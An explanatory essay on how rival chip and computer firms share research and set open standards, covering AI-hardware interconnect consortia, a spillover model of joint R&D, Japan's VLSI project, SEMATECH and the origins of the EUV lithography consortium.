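# Shared research and open standards for AI hardware: precedents from semiconductors and computing

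## Why competing firms share research and standards

Chip and computer makers compete on products but have often worked together on the underlying research and standards. Since the 1970s, rival firms in Japan, the United States and Europe have funded joint research, built common laboratories and written specifications that let one company's parts work with another's. Such work is pre-competitive when all the partners use the results in their products and nobody competes to sell the results themselves. A consortium, an organisation that several firms fund and govern, often runs it. AI companies do this too, and in 2026 OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD are writing networking specifications together.

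### What firms share

Competing firms can fund research together, as fruit growers do when they pay for one study of a blight that threatens all their orchards. They can share a facility that none of them would build alone, as airlines share a runway. They can also agree on an interface specification, which covers only how two products connect. Lamps from different makers work in the same wall socket because the makers use the same pins and voltage, but each maker designs the rest of its lamp independently.

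Joint research exposes a firm's know-how. William Spencer, a former head of the American chipmakers' research consortium SEMATECH, recalled in the Institute of Medicine's *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011) that one engineer arrived with orders from her employer to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." Yet the member companies had been working separately on the same problems, at a time when a new chip factory cost about a billion dollars. Sharing an interface specification gives away much less know-how, but it makes it easier for customers to switch to a competitor.

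### How a standard gets made

An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement on stated terms. A product can become a de facto standard because most buyers use it. Firms can also set a standard deliberately by going to a formal standards body, forming a consortium, signing a multi-source agreement (MSA) or adopting a design that one of them has published.

The IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Ethernet standard, is the formal body that matters most for computer networks. The *Standards Board Bylaws* of its standards arm, IEEE SA, open every standards meeting to all interested parties and forbid any one company to dominate. If a company fills a committee with its own people, the usual remedy is to count all their votes as one.

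A consortium writes its own rules, which can give its founders a lasting advantage. The *Bylaws of Serial ATA International Organization*, the group behind a common disk-drive connection, let Intel, Dell, PMC-Sierra and Seagate each appoint a director for as long as they remain members. The other five directors are elected. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which adapts Ethernet to AI clusters, uses a contract from the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that supplies standards projects with ready-made legal agreements. Under the October 2024 version, the steering members' committee gives final approval to every specification. The consortium's *Membership* page now offers applicants only the two levels below steering member.

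Membership fees for standards groups are small for a chipmaker. UALink is a link between AI chips, and according to the UALink Consortium's *Join Us* page, a company that wants only to read and implement the finished specifications pays $3,000 a year plus a $2,000 joining fee. For $15,000 a year plus $10,000 on joining, it also sees drafts and may join the technical working groups. The higher fee can give a company a head start, because it can help write a draft and begin designing to it before outsiders have seen it.

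A multi-source agreement (MSA) is a specification that a small group of firms agree on outside any formal standards body, so that several suppliers can make interchangeable parts. Hardy wrote in *New MSAs target modules and components* that MSAs were popular because standards committees could not keep up with the technology. The OSFP MSA's *OSFP (Octal Small Form Factor Pluggable) Multi-Source Agreement* (2021) covers a plug-in module that connects network equipment to a cable. It specifies the module's shape, electrical contacts and cooling, and leaves the internal design to each company. Intel, Nvidia, Google, Cisco and Huawei participate in the OSFP MSA.

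Setting standards quickly through multi-source agreements (MSAs) has drawbacks. In Gazettabyte's *Transceiver feature*, a trade article from about 2010, one executive complained that a couple of companies could work behind closed doors and then try to impose the result on the market. Another said that MSAs left gaps that had to be fixed later. Firms still use MSAs. In March 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI announced one for optical links inside AI machines, in OCI MSA's *Optical Scale-up Consortium Established to Create an Open Specification for AI Infrastructure*. The companies want several suppliers for each part.

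Finally, a firm may design something alone and publish it. In October 2024 Nvidia contributed parts of the design of its GB200 NVL72, a rack of AI chips, to the Open Compute Project (OCP), a foundation through which firms publish data-centre hardware designs (Nvidia, 2024). The contribution covered the rack, the mechanical design of the trays, the liquid-cooling specifications and the space for the cable cartridges. Other firms can build to these specifications but had no vote on them.

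| Route and example | Who votes | Who pays | Who owns the patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal body: IEEE SA | Individuals or member companies, depending on the project; the Standards Board then approves by 75% of members present | Individuals join working groups without a membership fee; companies need membership to vote in company-based groups | The inventing firms; IEEE asks them for a promise to license or not to enforce |
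| Consortium: Ultra Ethernet, under the Joint Development Foundation contract | Steering and general members, one vote per company; three quarters must agree if consensus fails | $5,000, $20,000 or $50,000 a year by level, plus Linux Foundation membership | The members, who promise licences on RAND terms |
| Multi-source agreement: OSFP MSA | Every participant, one vote per company; half must attend for a quorum | Each firm bears its own development and manufacturing costs | The participants, who promise licences on RAND terms |
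| Published design: Nvidia's rack | Nvidia alone decides the content | Nvidia pays for the design | Nvidia, subject to the licence under which it publishes |

A company can publish a specification and still hold patents on the inventions in it. A patent is standard-essential if anyone implementing the standard must either license it or infringe it. Its owner could demand excessive fees from the whole industry once factories have tooled up for the standard. A RAND commitment, which is a promise to license the patent on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, is meant to prevent this. IEEE SA defines a reasonable rate as one that excludes any value the patent gains from being in the standard. But the IEEE does not judge whether a patent is valid or essential, or whether a price is reasonable. The parties have to settle those questions through negotiation, arbitration or the courts.

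### The layers of an AI computer

Firms that cooperate on one layer of an AI computer often compete on the next. The lowest layer is the chip process, the steps by which a factory prints billions of transistors onto silicon. SEMATECH, Japan's VLSI project and the consortium behind extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns, all worked on this layer. Factories use the process to make accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Memory chips hold the model's numbers while the accelerator works on them, and common memory specifications gave rise to the Rambus patent dispute. Security hardware, which the TPM and Caliptra standards cover, sits beside or inside the processors and checks the code that starts the machine.

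The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so the links between accelerators matter as much as the chips. A scale-up network, such as Nvidia's NVLink or its competitor UALink, connects the accelerators in one or a few racks so closely that they share memory and act as one machine. A scale-out network, such as InfiniBand or its competitor Ultra Ethernet, joins many racks or servers into a cluster. (CXL, another shared standard, connects processors with memory and other devices.) The UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 Specification Overview* (2025) puts a scale-up group, or pod, at tens to hundreds of accelerators, and several joined pods at hundreds to tens of thousands. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia join hyperscalers to define optical scale-up interconnect*, growing clusters already use optical connections for scale-out. Scale-up links have relied on copper,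 which carries fast signals only a short distance, and the March 2026 agreement is meant to replace copper with optical connections.

On top sits the programming software, which turns a model into instructions for particular chips. Nvidia's CUDA is the best known.

### When joint research produces more research

Much of a firm's research reaches its rivals even if the firm doesn't share it, because engineers change jobs and competitors take products apart. The benefit that other firms get without paying is called a spillover. Spillovers discourage research because the firm that funds it gets only some of the return. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) shows when firms can correct this by deciding jointly how much research to do.

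In their model, two firms make the same product, which sells at a price of a − bQ when their combined output is Q. If firm 1 does x₁ units of research and its rival does x₂, firm 1's cost per unit of output is A − x₁ − βx₂. The spillover β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.2, the rival's research lowers firm 1's unit cost by a fifth as much as it lowers the rival's own. Doing x units of research costs γx²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The firms first choose how much research to do, then compete on output.

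It is easiest to solve the second step first. With research fixed, each firm picks the output that earns it most, given what the other makes. Firm 1 produces

q₁ = ((a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂) / 3b

and earns bq₁² before paying for its research. The term to watch is (2β − 1)x₂. The rival's research makes the rival cheaper, which takes sales from firm 1, but it also leaks into firm 1's own costs. The leak outweighs the lost sales only if β is above one half.

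Now the research decision. A firm acting alone adds research until the last unit earns just what it costs, which happens when 2(2 − β)q₁/3 = γx₁. The firms are identical, so both do the same amount x, and substituting the output formula gives

x (alone) = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)).

If the firms instead choose research to maximise their combined profit, while still competing on output, each unit also counts for what it does to the partner. The factor 2 − β becomes (2 − β) + (2β − 1), or 1 + β, and the result is

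x (joint) = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²).

Firms that choose their research levels together therefore do more research than they would separately when 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, that is, when β is above one half. Below that, research mostly takes business from the partner, so firms that decide together do less of it. The table shows the results for a − A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 4, with a starting cost A of at least 30 so that research never pushes costs below zero.

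| Spillover β | Research decision | Research per firm | Total output | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Alone | 11.4 | 75.8 | 1,177 |
| 0.2 | Joint | 7.2 | 72.5 | 1,208 |
| 0.8 | Alone | 7.6 | 75.8 | 1,320 |
| 0.8 | Joint | 12.2 | 81.3 | 1,355 |

Profit rises in both cases, but customers gain only when spillovers are large, so the firms' eagerness to cooperate does not show that the public will benefit. The argument for cooperating on research also does not extend to products. If the two firms at β = 0.8 also set their output together, research would rise to 14.1 but output would fall to 62.7, well below what they make as full rivals.

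The partners can also change β. In a correction published under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) noted that generic research leaks more than work on a specific product, and that an integrated laboratory can raise β to as much as 1 among its members. By their formula, two firms that start at β = 0.2 would each do 11.4 units of research if they worked separately, 7.2 if they coordinated budgets but left β unchanged, and 14.3 if they pooled everything. So a consortium's effect on research depends a good deal on whether its members actually share their results.

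The model leaves out a great deal, as its authors said. It assumes that research always succeeds, that running a joint project costs nothing, that no partner holds back its best engineers, and that the two firms are the same size. *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) drops the equal-size assumption. The model also treats joint and private research as alternatives, though real firms do both. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* presents a later model in which firms can do both. In it, the two kinds of research reinforce each other, and the joint share lies between 20% and 80% and grows with spillovers. β is also hard to measure, which complicates any test on real consortia.

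### Why a market leader may refuse

Firms in similar market positions have similar reasons to cooperate, but a market leader has more to lose, above all from a common interface that lets customers switch suppliers. Marek Tlalka of Luxtera, an optical-chip company, told Gazettabyte that under a multi-source agreement, a firm could design the best product and be replaced by a cheaper competitor six months later.

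Suppose a leader sells 80 of the 100 units in a market at a profit of 30 each, and so earns 2,400. A common standard might enlarge the market to 150 units, but if the leader's share falls to half and its profit per unit to 20, it earns only 1,500. Its rivals' sales rise from 20 units to 75. In this case, the rivals will campaign for the standard and the leader will stay away, even though buyers would be better off with it.

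A market leader can also share some layers of its technology and keep others closed. Nvidia published its GB200 rack design in 2024 and said it planned to do the same for the later Vera Rubin rack. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which several of Nvidia's competitors founded, has listed it as a member. Yet Fierce Network's *Here's what Nvidia's OCP contributions tell us about AI's progress* observed of the 2024 contribution that openness was still lacking for AI servers themselves. This selective openness makes commercial sense because customers must buy racks, cooling and optical cables to use Nvidia's chips, and the cheaper and more plentiful these are, the more chips Nvidia can sell.

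## SEMATECH and Japan's VLSI project

### Japan's joint laboratory

Between 1976 and 1980, five Japanese companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) ran a joint research programme on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which meant fitting many more transistors onto each chip. None of them had asked for a joint laboratory. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, traces the idea to politicians in the governing Liberal Democratic Party, who feared that IBM would soon sell a computer built with VLSI chips. The companies wanted subsidies without supervision, and the industry ministry, MITI, expected them to resist the laboratory, but they accepted it to get the money.

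The programme cost about 70 billion yen ($288 million). By Sakakibara's account, the government provided 30 billion yen of that as interest-free loans to the companies. METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI, gives similar figures, though the National Academies puts the government's share at 60% rather than about 40%. Sakakibara estimates that the yearly budget was two or three times what the five companies could have spent on chip research themselves, but the chairman of Texas Instruments remarked that his company alone spent that much.

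The companies divided the work by how close it was to a product. About 100 researchers worked in a joint laboratory on "common and basic" technology, mainly ways to print finer patterns and make better silicon crystals. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi developed applied technology in one group of laboratories, and NEC and Toshiba did so in another. Yasuo Tarui, who headed the joint laboratory, credited part of its success to this choice of problems, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. The joint laboratory left out design work, which was too close to the companies' products. Most of the programme's research took place in the companies' own laboratories, according to the National Academies.

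The companies argued for about six months over where to put the joint laboratory before they settled on a wing of NEC's research centre. Sigurdson (2004), in *VLSI Revisited*, reports that the laboratory had a separate entrance and dining room so that NEC would gain nothing from hosting it. Tarui chose the researchers himself and asked their employers to lend them. He divided them into six teams, each with people from different companies.

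The managers then gave the researchers reasons to talk to each other. They chose some problems that all six teams needed to solve, such as the warping of wafers, the thin silicon discs on which factories make chips. Once or twice a month, about 40 researchers met to report results, and on Saturdays each team opened its rooms to the others. The researchers' own companies continued to evaluate them so that they would not feel cut off. Masato Nebashi, the retired MITI official who ran the association, said he drank with the researchers as often as he could to hear their complaints. When the project ended, the researchers all went back to their companies.

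### What the VLSI project achieved

By March 1980 the project had built three kinds of machine that used electron beams to draw lines a micrometre wide or less. The association had applied for more than 1,000 patents, about half of them for work in the joint laboratory. Researchers from different companies shared credit for 16% of the applications. After American chipmakers complained that they could not use the patents, MITI announced it would license them to US companies.

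METI credits the VLSI project with raising Japan's share of the world chip market from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. It also puts sales of products that used the project's results at more than 2.2 trillion yen over five years. But these figures do not show what the companies would have sold without the project. Sigurdson attributes the companies' success partly to good quality control and to profits from their other businesses, which paid for large factories.

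The VLSI project's main technical prediction was wrong. Three of its six teams worked on printing fine patterns, in the expectation that chipmakers would need electron beams in the 1980s, but engineers kept improving machines that print with light. This progress and American complaints about unfair subsidies weakened the case for a second stage of the project.

About 50 outside companies, including the toolmaker Canon, helped to build the project's experimental machines. The association paid them but did not share its research results. Sigurdson suggests that this rule may have helped create a lasting barrier between Japan's chipmakers and its toolmakers. Yet some company insiders told Sigurdson that only the toolmakers had benefited from the project. Foreign suppliers' share of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment did fall, from 70–80% early in the project to about 50% in 1980.

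### How American chipmakers organised SEMATECH

By the mid-1980s, Japanese chip factories were well ahead of American ones. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said that American plants got 80–90% of their wafers through the production line, compared with 98% in Japan. He also said that Japanese plants produced two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment.

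Fourteen American companies formed SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") in 1987 to close this gap. They included Intel, IBM, Motorola, Texas Instruments, AMD and AT&T. The Defense Department, which did not want to depend on foreign chips, agreed to contribute up to $100 million a year if the members matched it. A 1984 law had already reduced the antitrust risk of joint research.

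According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured large companies, since a company with chip sales of $50 million would have paid 2% of them and one with sales of $3 billion only 0.5%. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the fee or spare their best engineers for a year or more. SEMATECH also refused foreign-owned companies. In 1988 it turned away the American business of a Japanese chipmaker. Irwin and Klenow identify the chipmaker as Hitachi, but *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) identifies it as NEC.

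SEMATECH's members controlled its research programme. According to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a board drawn from the member companies set general policy and chose the chief executive. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had a seat on the board but no vote. Below the board, one committee of members' staff set research priorities and others advised on particular projects. The government paid through grants, without the fixed milestones of a defence contract, so SEMATECH could change its plans as it learned. Its charter barred it from making chips for sale.

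In its early years SEMATECH had 650–700 staff in Austin, Texas. About 220 of them were on loan from member companies, usually for 6 to 30 months. According to one account quoted by CSIS, these visitors did most of the advanced technical work. They also brought their companies' best practices and promoted SEMATECH's results when they went home. But some arrived with pet projects that had little to do with the research plan, and SEMATECH had to set up an investment council to control spending. Companies also risked losing the people they lent. William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH from 1990 to 1997, told the Institute of Medicine that the best engineers tended to leave if their employers did not reward them on their return.

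### From chipmaking to chipmaking equipment

SEMATECH first planned to run two production lines, one with memory technology from IBM and the other with memory technology from AT&T. Moore recalled that this plan made little progress despite heavy spending. Some members expected SEMATECH to give them the next generation of chip technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. The staff also found that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume.

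So SEMATECH turned to the companies that supplied its members with machines and materials. Irwin and Klenow report that it spent less than $30 million on projects with equipment makers in 1989, and about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991. Its spending on equipment for experiments on its own lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to short-term projects, meant to produce usable results within one to three years.

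Competitors could agree on equipment more easily than on chipmaking processes. A chipmaker competes partly on how it runs its factory, but it buys its machines from suppliers that also sell to its rivals. It can tell a supplier that a machine breaks down too often without revealing how it makes its chips. Many American toolmakers were small firms with a single product, and Moore said SEMATECH could centralize much of the work that each chipmaker had been doing to improve the toolmakers' machines. All the members also had reason to worry about losing these suppliers. Japanese firms were taking over the market for the most important machines, and one of them, Hitachi, also competed with the members in memory chips.

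Research on equipment has a large spillover, because chipmakers outside the consortium can buy the improved machines too. SEMATECH at first tried to limit this by barring toolmakers that accepted its help from selling the resulting equipment to non-members for a year. Non-members objected strongly, as did the toolmakers, who lost sales, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. After that, members had only the right to buy the new machines first, which put them six to nine months ahead.

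### Testing, benchmarks and roadmaps

SEMATECH set aside a third of its clean-room space for testing new equipment, CSIS reports. Engineers from chipmakers and toolmakers worked there together. They tested each new machine on its own and used computer models to predict how it would behave in a complete production line. This produced results 25% sooner than the original plan of testing each machine in a complete line, and the results were just as accurate.

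Members also had to agree on what they wanted from a machine. SEMATECH worked with toolmakers to agree on performance targets, then contracted with them to build equipment that met those targets. It also developed a common method for calculating what a machine would cost a factory to own and run. Before SEMATECH, manufacturing engineers from different chipmakers had no forum in which to agree on what to ask of their suppliers. By the early 1990s, SEMATECH was holding more than 200 meetings a year on manufacturing.

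Members submitted about 50 measures of performance to SEMATECH to compare their factories. Each company could recognise its own figures in the results but did not know whose the others were, so it could see if it was behind without revealing this to its competitors. One member found that it paid the most for electricity and used the data to negotiate a lower rate. The comparison worked because companies only had to learn that a better result was possible and did not need to know how a rival had achieved it.

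The industry roadmap extended this coordination years into the future. Chipmakers and suppliers agreed on which technologies the industry would need and when, so that toolmakers could have machines ready. The industry had drawn up roadmaps before SEMATECH, but CSIS credits the consortium with giving impetus to what became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Moore said that chipmakers had to switch from 200- to 300-millimetre wafers at the same time because toolmakers could not afford to develop separate generations of equipment for the two sizes. Even so, some toolmakers invested in 300-millimetre equipment before chipmakers were ready to buy it, and they blamed SEMATECH for pushing too early.

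*Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* reports that many observers credited roadmaps with the silicon chip industry's 15% annual growth in the 1990s. This claim is hard to check because nearly the whole industry followed the same roadmap. The last edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors came out in 2016, and the IEEE took over the work with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems.

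### GCA, departures and the end of federal money

SEMATECH could improve a supplier's machines without making the supplier successful. The American company GCA made wafer steppers, which print the pattern of a chip across a wafer one section at a time. According to Sigurdson, GCA had about 90% of the world market until the early 1980s. Nikon entered the market in 1980 and Canon in 1983. Both had supplied equipment or services to Japan's VLSI project. SEMATECH invested $75 million in GCA, but the company closed.

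CSIS calls this perhaps SEMATECH's biggest failure. Critics at the time blamed the consortium's determination to save American companies in an industry that was becoming global. SEMATECH's rules gave members the first chance to buy the equipment it funded but didn't require them to buy it. CSIS adds that Congress learned from the failure in 2022, when the law that created the National Semiconductor Technology Center allowed for partners in Europe and Japan.

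SEMATECH also lost members over its turn towards suppliers. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that SEMATECH had been founded to develop processes for more advanced chips and was now handing out grants to equipment companies. Their departures left 11 members. The number of American chip companies grew rapidly in the following years, but Moore said that essentially none of the new ones joined.

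In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up federal funding, which Flamm and Wang say ended in fiscal 1996. Moore put the government's total contribution at about $850 million. The remaining members then spent more on SEMATECH than they had while the government was paying half. SEMATECH also began to admit foreign companies, first for the work on 300-millimetre wafers and later as full members. By the early 2000s the consortium, renamed International SEMATECH, had 13 members, five of them foreign.

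The consortium later declined. In 2004 it turned its research factory into a separate for-profit subsidiary. The consortium moved to Albany in 2007 after New York State offered funding, and in 2015 the state's polytechnic university absorbed what remained of it.

### Did members spend less on research?

Irwin and Klenow considered two reasons why companies might have joined SEMATECH. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members agreed to pay for research whose benefits spread so widely that each would otherwise have left it to the others, so their research spending should have risen. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stopped repeating one another's research, so their spending should have fallen.

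Irwin and Klenow expressed the sharing hypothesis as a formula:

effective research = own research + (1 + λ)θ × all members' contributions

A company's effective research is the research that adds to its knowledge. The government matches members' contributions at a rate λ, which is 1 if it matches every dollar. One dollar of SEMATECH's research can replace θ dollars of a member's own. If 14 equal members each contribute 1% of their sales and λ is 1, SEMATECH's budget equals 28% of one member's sales. Each member can then cut its own research by 28θ% of sales without reducing its effective research. Including its contribution, its total spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales, or 1.8% of sales if θ is 0.1. Under the commitment hypothesis, total spending could rise by at most the contribution itself, which is 1% of sales.

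Irwin and Klenow examined whether SEMATECH raised or lowered its members' research spending, using the accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's 14 founders. Members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but non-members' spending rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership lowered research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8% of sales, after allowing for each company's usual level of research, its spending the year before, its age and conditions that affected the whole industry. A reduction of about 1.4% of sales came to $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

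Irwin and Klenow acknowledged that this method has limits. It compares members only with non-members, so if SEMATECH had prompted non-members to do more research, members would appear to have cut theirs. Companies also chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 founding members about their spending. Of the five that replied, three reported no change and two said that SEMATECH had allowed them to spend less.

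Flamm and Wang reran Irwin and Klenow's analysis for the National Academies and found serious errors. Irwin and Klenow had swapped their results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One estimate, printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been 0.01. The sample was also a poor match for SEMATECH. All six members were large chipmakers with a wide range of products, but only 11 of the 71 companies sampled fitted that description, and 12 did not make or design chips at all. Flamm and Wang therefore tried narrower groups, then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998.

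| Companies compared | Method | Fall in members' research, in % of sales | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Klenow's full sample | All companies count equally | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Irwin and Klenow's full sample | Larger companies count for more | 1.53 | 0.52 |
| Only chipmakers with a wide range of products | Larger companies count for more | 1.29 | 1.14 |
| Larger sample of chip companies, to 1998 | Larger companies count for more | 3.70 | 1.37 |
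| Larger sample of chip companies, to 1998 | As above, but comparing changes from year to year | 1.02 | 2.60 |

Only two of the five estimates in the table are at least about twice their standard error, the usual threshold for considering chance an unlikely explanation. Comparing changes from year to year avoids a known bias in the original method but makes the estimate much less precise. Flamm and Wang concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that their model fitted the data badly. When Flamm discussed the work at a National Research Council symposium, he put the difference between members and non-members at about zero.

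### What a fall in spending would mean

Even a reliable estimate of how much SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending would not show whether it was worth its subsidy, because that spending could fall either through less duplicated work or through taxpayers covering part of the bill. Suppose 14 companies each spend $5 million testing the same machine. If SEMATECH tests it once and shares the result, total spending falls from $70 million to $5 million with no loss of information. If the companies would have shared the test anyway and the government pays half, their spending falls from $5 million to $2.5 million, but total spending stays the same because taxpayers pay the rest.

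Irwin and Klenow thought the fall in members' R&D spending supported the sharing hypothesis, and that sharing needs no subsidy because companies already gain from it. Their estimate of the fall, $300 million, suggests that the subsidy did not simply replace private money. The fall is three times the government's yearly contribution, so dollar-for-dollar replacement could explain at most a third of it.

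Flamm and Wang disputed the link between the fall and the sharing hypothesis. As in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, companies that commit to research jointly may also spend less if little of it spills over to their partners. Sharing can raise spending when joint research makes private projects more attractive. Suppose two chipmakers each need $90 million of preliminary research before starting their own $40 million project, which would earn $120 million. Alone, each would spend $130 million and lose money, so neither goes ahead. If they split the preliminary research, each spends $85 million and makes a profit. Their combined research spending rises from nothing to $170 million, though neither company's work has leaked to the other.

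Flamm and Wang also argued that sharing can justify a subsidy. They cited Kenneth Arrow's argument that an inventor usually cannot charge each customer as much as the invention is worth to them. Society may therefore gain more from a project than the companies that pay for it do, even if their competitors learn nothing.

### What SEMATECH was worth to its members

Two other studies looked for benefits more directly. In one, described by Flamm and Wang, Link, Teece and Finan estimated the private rate of return on a sample of SEMATECH projects that had finished by April 1993. They asked member companies what each project had been worth to them. Few members had kept track of this, and the researchers counted a benefit as zero if a company would not put a number on it, so they thought their results were probably too low. But some of the numbers that companies did give must have been guesses.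 The study did not try to measure benefits to anyone other than the members.

Horrigan examined how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. If investors expect an announcement to raise a company's profits, its shares should rise more than usual. Shares rose strongly for members that made both chips and computers or other systems, such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T. They barely moved for members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and AMD. There was also some evidence that non-members gained, which fits the idea that better equipment helps the whole industry. Flamm and Wang do not explain the difference between the two groups of members. Competition may have led chipmakers to pass much of their cost savings on to companies that used chips.

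Intel thought it had saved $200–300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year, according to a 1992 press report that Irwin and Klenow cite. The strongest evidence of private value is that most members went on paying after the subsidy ended. This shows that SEMATECH was worth its price to them in the late 1990s, after years of public money had helped to build it, but not that they would have founded it without the government. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced Moore at the symposium, thought this unlikely, because government involvement had made companies feel that they could not risk being left out.

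### Why the American industry recovered

American chipmakers regained the lead in the world market by the mid-1990s, and many in the industry gave SEMATECH some of the credit. Irwin and Klenow warned against giving it too much. The dollar had fallen, which made American chips cheaper abroad, and a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition. Industry profits also began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH had barely started work.

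The market had shifted towards products that American companies made well. Most American companies had given up on the standard memory chips at which Japanese companies excelled, and demand for microprocessors was growing much faster. In 1996 American companies made 72% of the world's microprocessors and related chips, and Intel alone made 43%. Meanwhile, South Korean companies were taking the memory market from Japanese companies.

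The share of chips that were usable rose from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991 at American factories, and from 75% to 93% at Japanese ones. SEMATECH worked for this kind of progress, but American companies were also copying Japanese quality control on their own.

Moore argued that SEMATECH was a very good public investment, because Intel was by then paying more tax every quarter than the government had ever spent on the consortium. The comparison is valid only if SEMATECH was responsible for a good part of Intel's profits. Intel estimated that SEMATECH had saved it $200–300 million, and it owed most of its growth to microprocessors, which SEMATECH did not design.

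## The consortium behind extreme ultraviolet lithography

In 1997 three American chipmakers, Intel, Motorola and AMD, set up a company called EUV LLC to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a new way of printing chips. Unlike SEMATECH, which had spread its money over many kinds of equipment and failed to save GCA's lithography business, EUV LLC backed a single technology and paid government laboratories to work on it. Factories now use EUV lithography for the most advanced AI chips, but only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines.

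### Why EUV light needed a new kind of machine

Lithography prints a circuit onto a wafer much as a darkroom prints a photograph. A machine projects a pattern from a plate, called a mask, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The factory develops the coating, etches the pattern into the layer beneath, and repeats the process dozens of times to build up a chip.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Engineers use a simple formula:

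smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k depends on the rest of the process. If k is 0.3, a machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35 can print features of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a machine with the same k and an NA of only 0.33 can print features of about 12 nanometres. Factories can print finer patterns with the older light by exposing each layer several times, but this is slow. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites an ASML estimate that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older light and nine with EUV.

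Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors must be accurate to about the width of an atom. They also absorb some of the light, and if each reflects 70% of what reaches it, ten in a row pass on less than 3%. The source therefore has to be bright, but EUV light is hard to produce. Today's machines fire lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and the vaporised tin gives off the light.

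Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early results in 1986, but the audience "seemed unwilling to believe" them. That year, a reviewer for the US government rejected a proposal from AT&T's Bell Laboratories, arguing that nobody would ever need such fine patterns. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, took up the idea in 1988.

A toolmaker had little reason to pay for all this alone. Perfect mirrors would be worthless if the light source, the mask or the coating failed, and chipmakers might choose another technology anyway. IBM had spent 25 years on X-ray lithography, and Bell Laboratories was working on electron beams. In 1997, a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to replace ordinary lithography.

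### How the chipmakers hired the national laboratories

Intel had more to lose than the toolmakers if chips stopped improving. Its chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992. Intel's research director later proposed risking a billion dollars on an industry-wide project. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, Grove pounded the table in anger but gave in after Gordon Moore saw no alternative.

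The Energy Department, which owned the weapons laboratories, was cutting its support. According to Physics Today's *Intel, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices Enlist 3 DOE Labs*, the laboratories had spent about $25 million on advanced lithography since the early 1990s. Intel asked other chipmakers to share the cost of continuing, but they were reluctant, so Intel set up a company in which they could buy stakes later, once the risk looked smaller. Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) reported that new American members had to pay at least $5 million. Micron, IBM and the German chipmaker Infineon eventually joined the three founders.

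EUV LLC signed a cooperative research and development agreement with the Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories. Under American law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment to such a project but cannot give money to its partner companies. EUV LLC's member companies paid the full cost. In Intel's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Conference Call* (1997), Energy Secretary Federico Peña said that over three years the members would pay the laboratories $130 million and contribute another $120 million in materials, equipment and staff. Later accounts often describe the whole $250 million as a payment to the laboratories. The programme eventually reached $300 million, according to Sandia Lab News.

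For this money, the members got about 100 full-time researchers who already knew the subject. EUV LLC also got exclusive rights to use the laboratories' inventions in EUV lithography, while the laboratories kept the rights for other uses. If the laboratories invented a better way to polish mirrors, for example, EUV LLC would control its use in printing chips and the laboratories could license it for telescopes. The government could use the EUV inventions for defence without paying royalties.

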